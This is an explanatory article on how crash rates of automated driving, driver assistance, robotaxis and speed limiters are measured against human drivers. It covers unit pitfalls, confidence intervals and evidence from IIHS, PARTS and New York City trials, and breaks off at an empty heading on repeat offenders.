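# Do automated driving systems reduce crashes? How driver assistance, driving interventions and robotaxis are measured against human drivers

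## What do automated driving, driver assistance and crash rate mean?

Driving automation is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Many new cars brake by themselves when a collision is close, some hold their lane and speed for miles while the driver watches the road, and in several American cities people ride in taxis with nobody at the wheel. People commonly hope that this technology will reduce crashes. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) reports 5.9 million police-reported crashes and 42,514 deaths in the US in 2022.

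There is no single answer to whether automation brings those numbers down. In *RAVE Checklist*, a set of recommendations from safety researchers, insurers and robotaxi companies, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) regard "is it safer than human drivers?" as too broad a question to study because it leaves open which system, which crashes and which drivers. For automatic emergency braking, researchers can compare cars that have it with similar cars that lack it. A 2017 study by Cicchino found that a collision warning plus automatic braking halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead. According to the robotaxi company Waymo, such collisions are about a quarter of all crashes, so halving them removes perhaps an eighth of the total. Robotaxis have no matching version without the technology, so researchers have to compare the company's crash reports with police records of human drivers.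 This comparison is harder, and the result applies only to one company's cars on the streets where they run.

### Four kinds of system

Crash avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, act briefly when a collision is near. The human drives and stays responsible the whole time.

Other devices restrain a reckless driver. An alcohol interlock keeps the engine from starting until the driver gives a clean breath sample, and a speed limiter stops the car from going much faster than the posted limit. These devices take some choices away, but the human still does the driving and is responsible for it.

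Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both on sale to the public, require a driver who stays alert and can take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, names two risks specific to this arrangement in its news release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Supervising is monotonous, so attention fades, and many drivers trust the system too much.

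A driverless vehicle does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and needs no human driver there. Waymo's taxis are the main example, though a car can contact the company's remote staff for help interpreting an unusual situation.

Engineers classify most driver assistance and automated driving systems on a scale from 0 to 5, which the standards body SAE International launched in 2014. The descriptions below follow those of IIHS and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

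| Level | What the system does | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly in an emergency | The human | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | The human | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, continuously | The human, who must supervise throughout | Super Cruise, BlueCruise |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | The system, with a human in the driver's seat ready to take over on request | Very rare |
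| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions | The system | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system | None exists |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign that reproduces SAE's chart, labels Level 2 and below "You are driving" and Level 3 and above "You are not driving". At Level 2 and below, a low crash rate reflects the human and the machine together, so it doesn't show how the machine would do alone. The same is true of a Level 4 car being tested with a safety driver, which is why Scanlon and colleagues, in the checklist, rule out claims about driverless service based on supervised driving.

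A level describes a feature while it is running, so a car with BlueCruise drops to Level 0 or 1 when the driver switches that feature off. The levels also don't cleanly separate emergency braking from other features. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows for crash avoidance features in vehicles at any level, and from Level 3 up it treats avoiding crashes as part of the system's job. A car with partial automation often has automatic braking, so a study that credits its crash record to automated steering may be measuring the effect of the braking.

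### Crashes, vehicles and miles

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, the amount of driving in which they happened. Exposure is usually measured in miles, though studies of insurance data sometimes use insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year). A crash count alone means little. Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, so its crashes there could have multiplied even as its driving improved. US law requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and its rivals publish little or none, so IIHS considers it impossible to know how often the rivals' vehicles crash.

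A crash rate can count crashes or crashed vehicles, and several research teams have confused the two. Waymo's safety pages illustrate the difference with an example in which the entire population of human drivers is two cars. Each drives 100 miles, and then they hit each other. That makes one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, which is a crash-level rate. It also makes two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles, which is a crashed-vehicle rate, also called a vehicle-level rate.

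If a robotaxi company's only car also drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car, the company records 1 crash per 100 miles, because it counts only its own car's miles and crashes. This is a crashed-vehicle rate, whatever the company calls it. If that rate is compared with the human figure of 0.5, the robotaxi seems to crash twice as often as people do. The correct comparison is with the human crashed-vehicle rate of 1, which is the same as the robotaxi's because every driver in the example went 100 miles and had one collision.

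Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues count 5,930,496 police-reported crashes nationally in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash involves 1.78 vehicles. An automated fleet that crashed exactly as often as the average human driver would have a rate of 3.3, so it would look 78% worse if compared with the 1.9. It would have to crash about 44% less often than people to appear equal to them.

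This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often give the number of crashes but not the number of vehicles involved. Scanlon and colleagues found it in five earlier studies of automated vehicles. All six authors work for Waymo, which gains from the correction, but the arithmetic is the same whoever does it. The checklist's working group, which included IIHS and several universities, made matching units a requirement.

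A rate of injured people per mile has a related flaw when the fleet is small. If a robotaxi and a human-driven car collide and one person is hurt, that injury counts toward both groups' rates. If two robotaxis collide and one person is hurt, the injury counts only once, toward the robotaxi rate, while both cars' miles count in the fleet's total. The fleet's rate would therefore fall as it grew and its cars encountered each other more often, even if they drove the same way.

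A crashed-vehicle rate counts vehicles in crashes regardless of who was at fault. It includes both a robotaxi that another driver hits from behind at a red light and one that crashes after running the light.

Companies and journalists often invert the crash rate and report miles per crash. This carries the same information, but differences between miles-per-crash figures are misleading. Scanlon and colleagues, in the checklist, imagine one automated vehicle that travels 1 million miles per crash against a human figure of 750,000, and another that travels 500,000 against a human figure of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, so they look equally impressive. But the first has 1 crash per million miles against 1.33 for humans, a cut of 25%, while the second has 2 against 4, a cut of 50%. Crashes per mile can also be added together, so 5 minor and 10 serious crashes per million miles make 15 in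 all, whereas miles-per-crash figures must be inverted first.

### Comparing two rates

A rate ratio is one group's crash rate divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means the groups have the same number of crashes per mile, and 0.5 means the first group has half as many. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the news release, counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had 4.06 per million miles. The rate ratio is therefore 0.32, meaning the Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile.

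Sixty-four crashes is a small number, and with slightly different luck it might have been 55 or 75. The 95% confidence interval accounts for this by giving the range of true ratios compatible with the data by the usual statistical standard. Here it runs from 0.25 to 0.40, well below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Its true rate of cyclist crashes could therefore be far below the human rate or more than three times as high. When an interval contains 1, the data are too uncertain to show which group is safer, and they don't show that the two are equally safe. Teoh and colleagues also put the rate at which other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars at 40% below the human rate, but the interval, 0.35 to 1.03, extends just past 1.

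The interval accounts only for chance. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes by reading the companies' accounts and judging which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They were sure of 25 and marked 39 as "maybe", but counted both to avoid understating the robotaxis' crash rate. Counting only the 25 would have given a ratio of about 0.12, far outside the published interval, so the choice of what to count affected the result more than chance plausibly could have.

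### How severe a crash must be to count

Crashes range from scraped bumpers to deaths, so researchers calculate rates at several levels of severity. The human rates below are national rates for 2022, calculated by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They cover cars and light trucks on roads other than interstates, and the fatal crash rate also excludes other freeways.

| Severity | What counts | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
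|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Any property damage or injury | 8.9 to 19.8, by estimate |
| Police-reported | The police filed a report | 4.10 |
| Any injury | Anyone in the crash had a reported injury | 1.21 |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag opened in any vehicle involved | 0.97 |
| Serious injury or worse | Anyone had a suspected serious injury or died | 0.11 |
| Fatal | Anyone died | 0.018 |

The figure for any contact is so uncertain because drivers do not report many minor crashes, and estimates of how many go unreported differ by a factor of two or more. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, had to report almost any damaging contact until a federal rule change in 2025. Many of these contacts were trivial. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both parties' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Teoh and colleagues examined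 736 automated-vehicle crashes across all companies and judged that only 22% were even possibly serious enough for a person to call the police. Crashes that serious are called "police-reportable", whether or not anyone filed a report.

Many crash statistics also have a category for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. This category works well enough for human drivers but poorly for robotaxis, because a robotaxi with a damaged sensor may have to wait for a tow, whereas a person can drive home with a cracked bumper. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 incidents and found 791 in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. When any tow made a crash count as severe, backing collisions made up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. When only a tow of the other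 vehicle counted, no backing collisions remained among the severe crashes.

Injury is a better test, but empty cars distort the comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, while about half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's data had nobody. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 66% of the human ones. Among driverless vehicles with people aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. Airbag deployment is also a physical event, so recording it takes less judgement than recording a complaint of neck pain.

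"Serious injury or worse" deliberately includes deaths. If the measure counted only serious injuries, a technology that turned every serious injury into a death would reduce the count to zero and appear to make driving safer.

Crashes become rarer with each step down the table, and police-reported crashes are more than 200 times as common as fatal ones. Scanlon and colleagues warn in the checklist that a given percentage cut in minor crashes does not imply the same cut in deaths, because the causes of minor and severe crashes only partly overlap. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and still publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes. At the national rate in the table, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over that distance.

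## Do systems that brake or steer in an emergency prevent crashes?

Emergency systems prevent crashes, but some prevent far more than others. Automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. Systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane prevent about 4 to 12% of the crashes they target.

### How the systems detect, act and let go

Electronic stability control, the oldest of the three main systems, helps a driver keep control in a skid. Sensors measure how far the driver has turned the steering wheel, how fast the car is rotating, how hard it is sliding sideways and how fast each wheel is spinning. From the steering angle and the speed, the system calculates how fast the car should be rotating. If the tail swings out, the car is rotating too fast, and the system brakes the outer front wheel to pull the nose back. If the car keeps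 going straight in a bend, the system brakes the inner rear wheel instead. It usually cuts engine power as well, and it stops intervening once the rotation matches the steering. The system doesn't detect the road or obstacles, so it follows the driver's steering even if that leads to a crash. It also can't add grip, so a car that enters an icy bend much too fast will still slide off.

Stability control reached the US in 1995 models. According to Mueller's overview for IIHS, *Advanced driver assistance*, it didn't become standard on every new model until 2017, and the share of cars on the road that have it won't reach 95% before the 2030s. Because there are no longer new cars without it to compare against, current research is mostly about the other two systems.

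Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to track the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision. A car 100 feet behind a stopped truck and approaching at 50 feet per second, about 34 mph, has two seconds before impact. As that time shrinks, the system warns the driver and readies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds force, and if the driver does nothing, it brakes by itself. The driver can usually override it by steering away or pressing the accelerator, and must take over as soon as the intervention ends.

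Braking that comes too late to avoid a crash can still make it less severe. In 2013, IIHS ran a Mercedes into the back of a parked Chevrolet at 25 mph and again at 12 mph, the speed to which the Mercedes's automatic braking would have slowed it. The first crash did about $28,000 of damage and the second $5,700.

Emergency braking is harder at high speed because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car from 45 mph in about 85 feet, but from 90 mph it takes about 340 feet, so the sensors have to recognise the hazard from much further away. Some older systems worked only up to a certain speed. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study mainly about partial automation, mentions BMW models whose basic version worked only up to 35 mph. Motorcycles and trucks are also harder to recognise, since a motorcycle is narrow and the back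 of a trailer looks little like the back of a car.

Lane departure prevention uses a camera to follow the painted lines. If the car starts to cross one and the turn signal is off, the system steers slightly or brakes lightly to bring it back. The driver can override it by turning the wheel. Many systems work only above about 40 mph, and the camera may not detect lines that are worn or covered by snow. Drivers who drift out of their lane are often asleep or incapacitated, so they may not respond to a warning, and a single correction may only delay the crash. Other cars leave the lane because they are already sliding, and small steering corrections do little to help them. Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, studied recordings of everyday driving and found that loss of control preceded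 22% of road-departure crashes and 69% of lane-departure crashes.

### Two ways to measure the effect

The more obvious design compares crashes per mile for the same models with and without the feature. Carmakers can tell which features a car left the factory with from its vehicle identification number, which also appears in police reports. Mileage is harder to get because police don't record how far cars drive. Cicchino used odometer readings from services, inspections and sales to work out average miles per day, then multiplied by the number of days the cars were insured. A regression then compared cars of the same model year in the same state whose drivers were of similar age and the same sex. These controls matter because people who pay extra for a safety package may already be more careful drivers.

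The second design, quasi-induced exposure, replaces miles driven with a count of crashes that the feature can't affect. For automatic braking, researchers use crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. A car that is driven more is hit this way more often, and its own automatic braking can't stop the vehicle behind it. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Ran into the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind |
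|---|---|---|
| Cars with automatic braking | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cars without it | 600 | 1,500 |

The cars without automatic braking ran into others three times as often as the cars with it, but they were also hit from behind 1.5 times as often, which suggests that they drove 1.5 times as far. Cars with the feature ran into another vehicle 200/1,000 = 0.2 times for each time they were hit from behind, and cars without it did so 600/1,500 = 0.4 times. Dividing the first of these odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.5. If crashes from behind keep pace with miles driven, automatic braking therefore cut striking crashes per mile by 1 − 0.5, or 50%.

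The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a data-sharing project between carmakers and NHTSA, tested that assumption by applying both designs to the same cars. The partnership's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) covers small SUVs and pickups from nine manufacturers. Those with automatic braking had 6,104 striking crashes in 66.8 billion miles, and those without had 5,213 in 23.7 billion, a raw reduction of 58% per mile. Controlling for model year, calendar year, state and fleet ownership lowered the reduction to 50% (95% confidence interval 47 to 53%). Quasi-induced exposure with the same controls gave 48% (44 to 51%).

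PARTS also used the mileage to check the stand-in crashes. Cars with automatic braking were rear-ended 6% less often per mile than cars without it, so the feature, or something that goes with it, slightly reduces crashes it shouldn't affect. This makes quasi-induced exposure underestimate the benefit a little. If the true reduction is 50%, a 6% drop in the stand-in crashes makes it look like 1 − 0.5/0.94, or 47%.

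### Rear-end crashes

The largest study of the question is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), which combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking were the striking vehicle in 115,248 crashes and were hit from behind in 364,432, compared with 467,649 and 618,350 for cars without it. These counts give an odds ratio of 0.42, a 58% reduction. After adjusting for the driver, the road, the weather and the vehicle, PARTS put the reduction at 49%, with an interval of 48 to 50%.

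One of these adjustments relies on an assumption that PARTS couldn't test with its data. Few cars from 2020 onwards lack automatic braking, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too. PARTS therefore estimated the yearly improvement among 2015 to 2019 models and subtracted the same trend from the results for later models, much as earlier researchers had done for stability control. If the trend changed after 2019, the estimates for newer cars are wrong. The apparent improvement in automatic braking, from 46% for 2015 to 2017 models to 52% for 2021 to 2023 models, depends partly on this adjustment.

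The partnership's independence is also open to question, because its members include the companies whose products it studies. According to NHTSA's web page *PARTS*, the US Department of Transportation pays for the partnership, the nonprofit MITRE runs the analysis, and the partnership acts only when every member agrees. It publishes no results by brand, so a buyer can't learn whose brakes work best. The overall figure is still credible, because the 2017 IIHS study, done before the partnership existed, got about the same answer with a different method. For pickups, IIHS found a 43% cut per registered vehicle year, as reported in F&I and Showroom's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

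PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) repeats the analysis by crash severity. The reductions below are shown with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each column also includes the more severe crashes in the columns to its right.

| Feature and target crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
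| Automatic braking, running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian automatic braking, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure prevention, leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| The same plus lane centering | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

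Automatic braking reduces injury crashes by a larger percentage than crashes overall, probably because it also makes some crashes too mild to injure anyone. The benefit is smaller for the worst crashes. PARTS suggests that these more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems can't handle. There were too few deaths to analyse separately, so the 42% is not an estimate of the reduction in deaths.

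Automatic braking also works less well in the dark, in bad weather, on curves, and when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, bus or heavy truck. PARTS found that it prevented 52% of striking crashes for drivers under 25 but only 35% for those 75 and over. Its effectiveness fell by about 4% with each extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight, although the effect of weight is hard to separate from that of vehicle type.

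PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), the newest report in the series, examined the same weaknesses with a different method. It used control crashes to account for who drives cars with automatic braking and where. These cars made up a larger share of striking crashes than expected on ice and snow, on curves and with older drivers, which suggests that the braking works less well in those cases. Icy and snowy roads add little to the total, because about 98% of these crashes happen on dry or wet roads.

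Newer emergency braking systems are also designed to respond to crossing traffic. The motoring organisation AAA tested four 2026 models at simulated intersections, and all passed the standard scenarios. But three of the four hit a vehicle that turned into their path, according to Automotive Fleet.

### Pedestrians, especially at night

Pedestrians are harder to avoid than cars because they can step out from between parked vehicles with a second's notice. Estimates of the benefit vary. Mueller cites a 2022 IIHS study that found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, and an insurance study that found 35% fewer likely pedestrian claims for Subarus with pedestrian detection. PARTS found a reduction of only 9%.

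Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the 9% also covers cyclists and scooter riders, whom some systems may not recognise. The raw PARTS counts give an odds ratio of 0.74, a 26% reduction, but statistical adjustment removes about two thirds of that reduction, compared with only about a sixth for rear-end crashes. An estimate that depends so heavily on adjustment is less reliable, and the true reduction could be anywhere from a few percent to about a quarter.

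The most important gap in these systems' performance is in the dark, where about three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen. The 2022 IIHS study found that the systems worked in daylight and on lit roads but struggled to detect people on unlit ones. PARTS found no difference by lighting, but it had only about 4,200 such crashes among cars with the feature, so it could easily have missed a difference. IIHS began testing how well cars detect pedestrians at night in 2022, and Mueller reports that newer systems do better. The PARTS crash data stop in September 2023, so they include few cars with these newer systems.

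PARTS found in 2026 that pedestrians aged 15 to 19 and over 65 also appear more often than average in the crashes of cars with pedestrian braking. But there is no control group for pedestrian age, so this might only reflect where newer cars drive.

### Lane departures

In the PARTS data, warnings without steering cut road-departure crashes by only 2%, with an interval from −1 to 5%. Systems that steer did somewhat better, and the table shows larger reductions for injuries than for all crashes. Two other studies found larger effects. Carrier Management (2017), an insurance trade publication, reported an IIHS finding of 11% fewer relevant crashes and 21% fewer with injuries. That study also counted sideswipes and head-on collisions, which PARTS left out. An NHTSA study of deaths between 2016 and 2022 found that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be in fatal road departures, but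 the interval runs from 2 to 42%.

Quasi-induced exposure is also less reliable here. Cars tend to get hit from behind in traffic but more often leave the road in rural areas with high speed limits, so being hit from behind is a poor measure of exposure to road-departure crashes. PARTS's estimate from mileage data, a 13% reduction, is inconclusive because its interval runs from −25 to 40%.

Some owners turn lane systems off, and none of these studies had data on whether a feature was on at the time of a crash. Mueller describes a check of more than 2,000 cars that arrived at dealerships in 2023. Automatic braking was on in 93% of them, but among cars with both lane warning and lane departure prevention, only 76% had both on. If those shares held on the road, and owners who switch the system off crash about as often as those who don't, a 5.3% reduction across all cars with the feature would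 mean about 7% for those who use it. Switching off therefore explains only a little of the weak result.

### The cost of braking for nothing

Automatic braking relies on a prediction about the next second or two, and that prediction is sometimes wrong. A car may brake for a steel plate in the road or a vehicle parked on the outside of a bend. The driver behind may then hit the car, and an annoyed owner may turn the system off. A system that brakes earlier avoids more collisions but also brakes unnecessarily more often.

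There is no good national count of false braking, since nobody has to report an event that ends without a crash, so regulators rely largely on complaints. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after a few hundred drivers complained of sudden braking with nothing in the way. Complaints can reveal a defect, but they don't give a rate, because most drivers never complain and some mistake a correct intervention for a false one. Track tests are more controlled. The US rule on automatic braking includes two for false braking, in which the car must drive over a steel trench cover and between two parked cars without braking hard. Passing them shows only that a system avoids false braking in those two situations.

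Crash records give indirect evidence about false braking. If it were a large danger, cars with automatic braking would be hit from behind more often than cars without it. In the PARTS mileage data, cars with automatic braking had 6% fewer such crashes, and the more cautious version of the analysis allowed for an increase of at most 3%. False braking surely causes some collisions, but too few to produce a clear increase.

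### Rules in the US and elsewhere

Almost every new car in the US already has automatic braking, although no federal rule requires it yet. Twenty manufacturers promised IIHS and NHTSA to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on December 2 that they had completed the last stage, which covers heavy pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds. The promise requires only a warning and fairly modest speed reductions.

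The federal rule, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is much stricter. By September 2029, cars must warn and brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, in the dark as well as in daylight. NHTSA amended the rule in November 2024 and later postponed the amendment's effective date to March 2025 (NHTSA, 2025). A court challenge was on hold in spring 2026 while the government prepared further changes, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

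In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the proposal, although the headline of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes NHTSA's administrator as saying that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Since nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, the delay mainly affects how well it must work at high speed and in the dark, where current systems are weakest.

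IIHS research has found that automatic braking reduces rear-end crashes about as much for heavy trucks as for cars. The US government has still only proposed requiring it on heavy trucks, and Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reported that officials planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026.

The European Union has required automatic braking on most new heavy trucks since 2015 and on all new cars since July 2024. In July 2026 it extended the car requirement to cover pedestrians and cyclists. It also requires emergency lane keeping. Japan began requiring automatic braking on new domestic car models in 2021. The United Nations standard behind the European and Japanese rules for cars covers speeds only up to 60 km/h (37 mph), so the American rule will be much stricter if it takes effect as written.

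## Can a car restrain a reckless driver, and how is the effect measured?

In the largest American trial, devices that stop a car from accelerating well above the speed limit cut severe speeding by about two thirds. Alcohol interlocks reduce repeat drunk-driving offences by about as much, but only while they are installed. The evidence on crashes is weaker than it is for automatic emergency braking. Most trials of speed limiters are too small to show an effect on crashes, so they measure speed instead.

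### How speed assistance works

Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the local limit, which it gets from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map and GPS, or both. Trucks have long had simpler devices called governors, which cap the top speed at, say, 65 mph and so don't enforce the limit on a 25 mph street. Speed assistance systems differ mainly in how easily the driver can override them.

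| Form | Trigger | What it does | How the driver can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 6 seconds just above the limit, or 3 seconds at 30% above | Flashes a symbol, then beeps for up to 5 seconds | Ignore it or switch it off |
| Resisting pedal | Within 1.5 seconds of passing the limit | Pushes the accelerator back against the foot for up to 20 seconds | Press harder or switch it off |
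| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds of passing the limit | Reduces engine power until the car is back at the limit | Press harder or switch it off |
| Hard limiter, New York City fleet | Reaching 11 mph above the limit | Blocks further acceleration | A button lifts the cap for 15 seconds |
| Hard limiter, Virginia offenders | Reaching the limit | Blocks further acceleration | 5 mph extra for 30 seconds, twice each time the car starts |

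The systems in the first three rows are among the options that the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) gives carmakers. The driver can switch off any of them, but the system comes back on the next time the car starts. A technician adds the hard limiters to an existing car. They can't apply the brakes, so the car may still exceed the cap while it coasts downhill or just after it enters a slower zone.

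### The New York City trial

New York City began putting hard limiters in its own vehicles in 2022. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 that had no limiter, matched as closely as possible by make, model, year and city agency. Most of the researchers work for the US Department of Transportation, and one works for the city department that runs the program. The study covered the 60 days before and after each limiter went live. It counted only the time a vehicle was going no slower than 5 mph below the speed limit, because a driver stuck in traffic has no chance to speed.

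The vehicles with limiters spent 3.17% of that time more than 11 mph over the limit before activation and 1.14% afterwards, a 64% reduction. The comparison vehicles' share rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. If the vehicles with limiters would otherwise have followed the same trend, their share would have reached about 3.47%, so the limiters cut severe speeding by about 67%.

The city didn't choose the vehicles at random, so the two groups may differ in ways the matching missed. But the time drivers spent up to 11 mph over the limit, where the device does nothing, didn't change. If the drivers had simply become more careful, it should have fallen too. The result also shows that a loose cap doesn't reduce milder speeding, since a driver can still do 31 mph in a 20 mph zone. Severe speeding fell by 82% on 50 mph roads but only by half on 25 mph streets, where it was already rare.

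Staying within a speed limiter's settings 99% of the time is almost no evidence that the limiter works, because severe speeding takes up very little of a city vehicle's day even without one. NYC DCAS (2023), the department that manages the fleet, announced that figure for its first 50 vehicles. In the later trial, vehicles stayed under the cap for 99.74% of all their driving time in the city, but the figure before activation was already about 99.3%.

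Another measure is the override rate. Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reports that drivers of the first 50 vehicles pressed the override button more than 600 times in 133,400 miles. That is about 4.5 presses per 1,000 miles, or two and a half hours in total at 15 seconds each. The city said most of the presses were in the early weeks. The rate is low, but it doesn't show whether drivers pressed the button because they needed to merge or because they were impatient.

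Transport for London, which runs the city's buses, has reported even larger reductions, according to Yahoodik and colleagues. In 20 mph zones, the share of time buses spent speeding fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on another. Employers can track and discipline bus drivers and city employees, so private owners may respond differently.

### Why most trials measure speed and not crashes

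Crashes are too rare for trials of this size to show whether limiters prevent them. The 270 New York vehicles drove about 191,000 miles in the 60 days after activation. At the national rate of 4.10 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, fewer than one would be expected to crash even without limiters. The city's wider program of 500 vehicles had covered 2.9 million miles by October 2024, enough for about 12 crashes at the same rate. If limiters prevented a third of them, the count would be 8, but chance alone could easily produce that drop. Speed data are far more plentiful, and the New York trial drew on 51 million log entries.

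Researchers therefore measure speed and use a formula to estimate crashes. A common rule of thumb is that fatal crashes vary with the fourth power of average speed. A 5% fall in average speed would then cut fatal crashes by about 19%, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81.

Yahoodik and colleagues list several European estimates. PROSPER, an EU-funded project, predicted 19 to 28% fewer deaths if buyers adopted speed assistance by choice and 26 to 50% fewer if governments required it. A Dutch study estimated 21% fewer deaths, and a British one 33% fewer crashes on 70 mph roads. Drivers also slowed down in field trials in Britain and Australia, and researchers used the change in speed to estimate the effect on injuries. All these figures are predictions. The rule of thumb also comes from roads where all the traffic changed speed, whereas a limiter slows only the car it is fitted to.

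Hard braking is another stand-in for crashes. The city reported 36% fewer hard-braking events in the first 50 vehicles. But according to Streetsblog NYC, their average speed also fell from 26 to 14 mph, far more than a cap on speeding could explain. The vehicles were probably doing more of their driving on city streets, which could have changed how often they braked hard.

Larger studies have trouble using quasi-induced exposure, the method researchers use for automatic braking. It requires a type of crash that the feature can't affect, and speed affects nearly every type.

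### Europe since speed assistance became compulsory

The EU has required speed assistance on new car models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. Comparing the crashes of newer and older cars won't isolate its effect, because the EU brought in automatic braking and emergency lane keeping under the same law.

The regulation requires manufacturers to report how much drivers travel with the system on and off, and how much they travel above the limit it displays. National authorities had to send these figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024. The figures would give a true override rate for ordinary drivers, but most of the public evidence comes from surveys. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that 54% of more than 1,500 drivers had turned off at least one of five assistance features. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated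 by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of more than 500 truck drivers didn't use their assistance systems continuously. Speed assistance was the second most commonly disabled system, after lane keeping. Neither survey figure gives the share of miles driven with speed assistance off.

One reason to switch off Intelligent Speed Assist is that it sometimes gets the limit wrong. The regulation requires the system to identify the correct limit for 90% of the distance in a road test, but a long stretch of motorway adds many miles and tests only one sign. Thatcham Research, an insurer-funded British centre, scored three cars at the points where the limit changed. According to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*, the worst car was right for 91% of the distance but at only 74% of the changes. The best car scored 98% and 90%.

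These errors are more serious when the car acts on them. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports Thatcham's worry that a wrong limit could cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car with adaptive cruise control. The most useful measure would be false interventions per mile, which distance scores don't provide. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety ratings, has at least made its test harder, according to its *On-road driving*. It drove a 100 km route until 2025 and now covers more than 2,000 km per model.

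### Repeat offenders and regression to the mean

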